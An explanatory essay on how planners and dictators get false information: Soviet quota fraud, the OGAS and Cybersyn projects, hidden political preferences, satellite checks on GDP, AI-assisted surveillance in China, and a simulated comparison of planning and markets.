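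Managers therefore understated their resources or overstated their output. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan reported impressive yields because it was also growing cotton on undeclared land. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in the Urals told Moscow that it had met its August quota, which it actually met on 15 September. At the end of September it therefore still had 44% of that month's quota to produce. The regional party leadership knew, but told the director to catch up quietly instead of exposing him. On 2 October the factory reported that it had exceeded the September quota, thirteen days before it actually met it. The scheme probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew the truth began to grumble.

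Most false reports needed accomplices. *Pripiski (plan fraud)* (Harrison 2016) gives the example of a steelworks that claims to have produced 100 tons but delivers only 70. The buyer could complain about the missing 30 tons, but he will need steel next month too, so he may sign for the full amount and hope that the works makes up the difference. Local party officials often joined in because the same figures affected their own careers. Moscow thus relied on people who gained from the false figures to correct them, and colleagues often took revenge on anyone who did speak up.

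The biggest scandal began when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided that his country should match American meat consumption per head by 1965. Deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised enormous increases, Khrushchev endorsed them in public, and other regions made similar promises. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as completed and counted some meat several times as it moved between provinces. The reported meat did not reach people's tables. When the scandal broke in January 1961, Larionov shot himself.

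Harrison also examined records of 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 party investigations from 1943 to 1962. The average false claim was 25% of the quota in the trials and 22% in the investigations. These were probably among the worst cases, since officials chose which ones to describe or investigate. Emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy told earlier researchers that small lies were common but large ones were rare because they were dangerous.

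Planners could have subtracted a steady exaggeration of, say, 5%, but the exaggeration varied from year to year. The economist Alec Nove suggested in 1956 that managers cheated about equally every year, which would have made the growth figures right even if the totals were too high. But the party investigations came in waves, and the frauds were larger in years when there were more of them.

Even so, the tank factory did produce what it had claimed, about two weeks late. The Soviet state won a war using reports like these, but it could not supply the meat it had promised.

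### A national computer network without a budget

In 1962 the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a computer network to help manage the whole economy. He wanted a main computer centre in Moscow, about 200 centres in other cities and thousands of terminals in workplaces. The Cosmos Institute reports that the plan alarmed the US government enough for the CIA to set up a special taskforce.

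The project, later known as OGAS, failed to get the money it needed in 1970, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. The Cosmos Institute puts its cost at more than a trillion dollars in today's money and says the authorities did not believe Glushkov's promise that it would pay for itself several times over. The historian Benjamin Peters puts more weight on politics. According to the MIT Press Bookstore, his book blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and bureaucrats. A ministry that controlled its own figures had reason to oppose a network that would let other ministries check them.

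The network would have carried reports faster and made the planners' calculations easier. It might also have exposed some frauds by comparing what a supplier said it had delivered with what the buyer said it had received. But a steelworks and its buyer could have agreed to enter the same false number.

### What Chile measured by telex

In 1971 Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was taking over Chilean companies faster than it could learn to run them. It asked for help from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics. Beer and a Chilean team designed a system called Cybersyn, which *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) describes in detail.

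Engineers visited each factory and chose the five or so figures that mattered most to its production. The system also tracked the share of workers absent, which Beer took as a measure of "social unease". Once a day the factory sent its figures to Santiago by telex, a machine for typing messages over a telephone line. A program on a single central computer looked only for unusual values. It was meant to warn the factory's own manager first and give him a set time to fix the problem before alerting his superiors. Beer's design thus handled the variety of a whole economy as Ashby had recommended, by leaving most of it to the people on the spot.

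Cybersyn was slower and smaller than its designers had hoped. Delays on the first computer exceeded 48 hours, so the team moved to another. By May 1973 the system was due to cover 26.7% of the nationalised industries, or just over a hundred. In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's book, Shalizi concludes that warnings reached decision-makers too late to be useful. When the program did find a problem, staff told the factory and headquarters at the same time, so factory managers lost the promised chance to deal with it alone. The screens in Cybersyn's famous futuristic control room showed slides that designers had drawn by hand.

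The telex machines were more useful than the computer. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to stop the economy, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government received about 2,000 telex messages a day, which helped it work out where to send fuel and materials and which roads were open. One official told Medina that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 truckers were on strike. Afterwards Allende received a daily report on the economy with figures only a few days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months. But he still had to reach a political compromise to end the strike, and he brought three senior military officers into his cabinet.

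*Networked Information and Industrial Output* (Edwards, 2026) estimates how much difference the system made during the strike, which cut industrial output by about 9%. Edwards used a model of twenty sectors to predict how much each would suffer, and found that the four sectors the government had prioritized did better than predicted by an average of 17 index points. But four sectors picked at random would have led the others by as much about one time in ten. The gains were also concentrated where the state owned the firms, supply chains were simple and the army helped with deliveries, so the telexes may explain only part of them. Food and drink producers, who needed coordination most, got no measurable protection.

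Truck owners went on strike again in August 1973. Medina's English account, *Project Cybersyn*, reports that the government again learned from the network which trucks and roads it could use, but the network could not stop opponents from attacking the trucks. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende. Five production figures and an absence rate from each factory could not have revealed the generals' plans.

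### What people hide from a ruler

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to criticise him, so he cannot tell real supporters from enemies who are pretending. Wintrobe thought dictators therefore buy loyalty as well as using force. A ruler can pay his officers far more than they could earn elsewhere, so that even those who dislike him have a reason to keep him in power. This takes more money, but it reduces his need to know what they think of him.

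The economist Timur Kuran studied how people misstate what they want because of social or political pressure, which he called preference falsification. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used a simple model to explain how this can hide a coming revolution even from the people who will take part in it.

Suppose ten people live in a town and all of them dislike the government. Each will protest only if enough others are already protesting:

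| | Number of protesters each person needs to see first | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| After | 0, **1**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |

In the first case, one person protests alone because everybody else is waiting to see at least two protesters. Then one resident becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one. She joins the first protester, the two of them bring out a third, and the protest grows to nine people. A ruler who knew exactly how many protesters nine of the ten residents needed to see, but missed the change in the tenth, could still expect only one person to protest.

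Some of this information may be unknown even to the people it describes. The woman who became braver may not have known how brave she was until she saw the first protester, so a survey the day before would have missed it even if she had answered honestly.

East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history. In 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. The Stasi knew about much of the discontent but could not prevent the regime's collapse that autumn. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months later, in which only 5% of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. Another 18% said they had expected one but not so soon, and 76% said it had surprised them completely.

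Researchers can estimate how many people hide their views without learning which ones do. They show half the people in a survey three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people support the government. If 85% say they do when asked directly, about 25% are probably pretending.

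Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China and reported in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. When Timothy Frye and colleagues tried it in Russia in 2015, the gap in support for Vladimir Putin was less than ten points. The amount people hide varies a good deal, and a ruler can partly measure it with an anonymous survey, but he can't learn which people are pretending.

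### Checking growth figures from space

Economic figures are easier to check than opinions. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite records of light at night, which economic activity produces and governments can do little to fake. The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

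For the same increase in light, autocracies reported higher growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 2% would report 2.7%. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez adds that the inflated figures are mostly for public investment and government spending. Autocracies avoid inflating their trade figures, which other countries can check against their own.

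These results show that the published figures are wrong, but not that the ruler believes them. He may keep accurate figures for himself and publish more flattering ones, or his officials may be deceiving him too, as Soviet managers deceived Moscow. The satellite data look the same in both cases.

A ruler can also make the problem much worse. Stalin disliked the results of the 1937 Soviet census, and the government executed the officials in charge. This must have taught their successors what to report, and it made every later count less useful to Stalin.

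A more careful ruler can look for measures that his officials have less reason to falsify. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, said in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the GDP figures were unreliable. A government could use satellite measurements of light at night in the same way. But if it promoted officials whose towns were brighter, some of them would presumably keep lights on just to raise the measurement.

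### Whether AI makes rulers better informed

Cameras let a government watch people directly, so it depends less on reports. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their areas. Fine weather usually brings out more protesters, but it had less effect in places that had already bought more of this technology. The cameras seem to have discouraged people from protesting.

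This is good evidence that AI can help a government keep control, but it doesn't show that the government learned what people thought. The government may not have needed to know. In Kuran's town, the police could prevent the revolution by frightening only the first protester into staying home, without knowing what anyone else would have done.

Better identification of opponents may also let a ruler spend less on loyalty. Xu Xu found in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that Chinese counties with more digital surveillance arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. This fits Wintrobe's account, because a government that knows whom to arrest has less reason to buy everybody's support.

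In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI may leave rulers worse informed. A system trained on data from a fearful society will repeat the distortions in that data, they say, and the ruler may trust the result because it comes from a machine. His decisions then shape the next round of data. Democracies have similar problems, but elections, courts and newspapers give people ways to point out mistakes.

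Suppose two districts are equally hostile to the government, and the police send six patrols to the north and four to the south. Every patrol finds the same number of offences, so 60% of recorded offences are in the north. If a program assigns patrols in proportion to past records, the north will keep getting six of the ten. The records will never show that the districts are equally hostile, however many years of data the police collect. The police could discover the mistake by sending equal numbers of patrols to both districts for a month, but only if someone suspected it and dared to suggest the test.

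The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument by training AI to identify social media posts that Chinese censors would remove. The AI was less accurate after more censorship and repression, because people had already stopped writing openly. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say what they really thought. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but data from uncensored platforms abroad helped. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign platforms to draw on.

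These findings can all be true of one country. A state may get better at breaking up protests while understanding less about why people wanted to protest. That is a poor basis for governing well and could eventually become dangerous if anger grew unnoticed, but a ruler may survive for a long time this way.

### Whether Walmart and Amazon are planned economies

Some socialists think the best evidence for planning comes from large companies. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that Walmart is already a planned economy on the scale of a country. Managers decide what goes where instead of having departments trade with one another, and the company shares sales data with its suppliers so that they can plan too. Phillips and Rozworski contrast Walmart with Sears, an American chain whose chief executive split it into competing divisions. The divisions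 fought one another for money and attention, and Sears went bankrupt in 2018.

Walmart and Amazon each sell more than $600 billion worth of goods and services a year, so a central office can coordinate an enormous number of products. Both companies also have much better information than Soviet planners had, because a till records what a customer bought and a store manager can't easily add sales that never happened.

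But both companies plan inside a market. When Walmart decides whether to buy another truck or rent another warehouse, it can compare prices that depend on what thousands of other firms would pay. As Rothbard pointed out, a firm that owned everything would have no such prices. Amazon is only partly a planner even on its own website. Independent sellers account for about 60% of the items people buy there, and they choose what to offer and what to charge.

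Walmart and Amazon also make expensive mistakes. Walmart gave up on Germany in 2006 after failing to win enough customers and lost about $1 billion on the sale of its stores. In 2014 Amazon took a charge of $170 million, mostly because it could not sell its Fire phone. In 2022 it found that it had built too many warehouses. Customers who disliked Walmart's German stores or the Fire phone bought from somebody else, which limited the damage, and the companies quickly learned that something was wrong. People who disliked Soviet flats had no other builder to choose. In 1960, officials in one city accepted 36 unfinished apartment blocks as complete, including some without roofs.

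Private firms also suffer from the misreporting that troubled Soviet planners. Harrison notes that accounting fraud occurs wherever managers report their results to an owner or a superior. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo had to meet aggressive sales targets, and many opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's targets worked much like a Soviet quota, but outside journalists, customers and regulators could expose the results.

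### A simulated planner against simulated markets

A computer simulation can test a planner and a market on the same economy in the same year, which is impossible with a real economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a simulation in which the planner won easily.

The simulated economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner gets an imperfect estimate of demand, calculates how much each sector has to produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms respond to prices that change over ten rounds. A second version of the market has smoother prices and more protection against shortages. A separate program gives each system a score, called a loss, which is a weighted average of eleven problems, such as unmet needs, inequality and corruption, so lower is better.

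| | Planner | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten simulated economies | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Average loss in five more | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| Essential needs unmet in a fuel crisis | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner beat both markets in every economy. It also stayed ahead when a search program looked for conditions that would make it lose. But Fernández Salguero warns that this does not show that planning works better in reality, and lists several ways the design favours the planner.

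The simulation assigns each of its 140 firms to one of 150 sectors at random, which leaves many sectors with no firms. The chance that a particular firm misses a particular sector is 149/150, so the expected number of empty sectors is 150 × (149/150)^140, or about 59. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7%) were empty. In a real market, somebody would open a bakery if nobody was selling bread, but firms in the simulation cannot enter an empty sector, while the planner sets production targets for all 150.

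The planner also knows which products each sector needs as inputs, while firms do not use this information. It receives an average of the local knowledge that Hayek thought so hard to collect. It automatically raises production of essential goods towards 94% of demand if there is enough capacity, which improves its score on one of the main tests. The program records the planner's violations of people's rights as zero, whatever the planner does.

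The simulation tests false reporting by having people exaggerate their needs to get more. On average, lying did not leave them better off, and an audit caught 91% of the lies. But the penalty was large, and the auditor always had an estimate of each person's true need that was fairly accurate and that nobody could corrupt. Such an auditor would have solved many of the Soviet planners' problems, but they did not have one. In the tank factory's case, the regional officials who should have exposed the fraud helped hide it.

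The simulation does support Lange on the narrower point of computing speed. A version of the basic production calculation with 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. Fernández Salguero expects the real difficulties to lie in data, incentives and politics.

### Knowledge that people kept to themselves

The director of the tank factory knew how much he had produced, and officials in Riazan knew that they were counting the same meat twice. They could have told Moscow in one sentence, but they had good reasons not to. A controller could obtain such facts by watching production directly, or by making it safe for people to report bad news.

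The records may make withheld knowledge look more important than it was, because a fraud can leave a police file or an angry witness, while a product that no Soviet factory thought of making leaves no record. The Soviet economy may have lost more from missing inventions than from all the false reports, and better inspectors would not have reduced that loss.

How much rulers knew about their economies is also a poor predictor of how long they lasted. Allende got more up-to-date production figures than any Chilean president before him, but the army overthrew him within three years of taking office. Stalin, who had census officials shot for a count he disliked, held power until he died.
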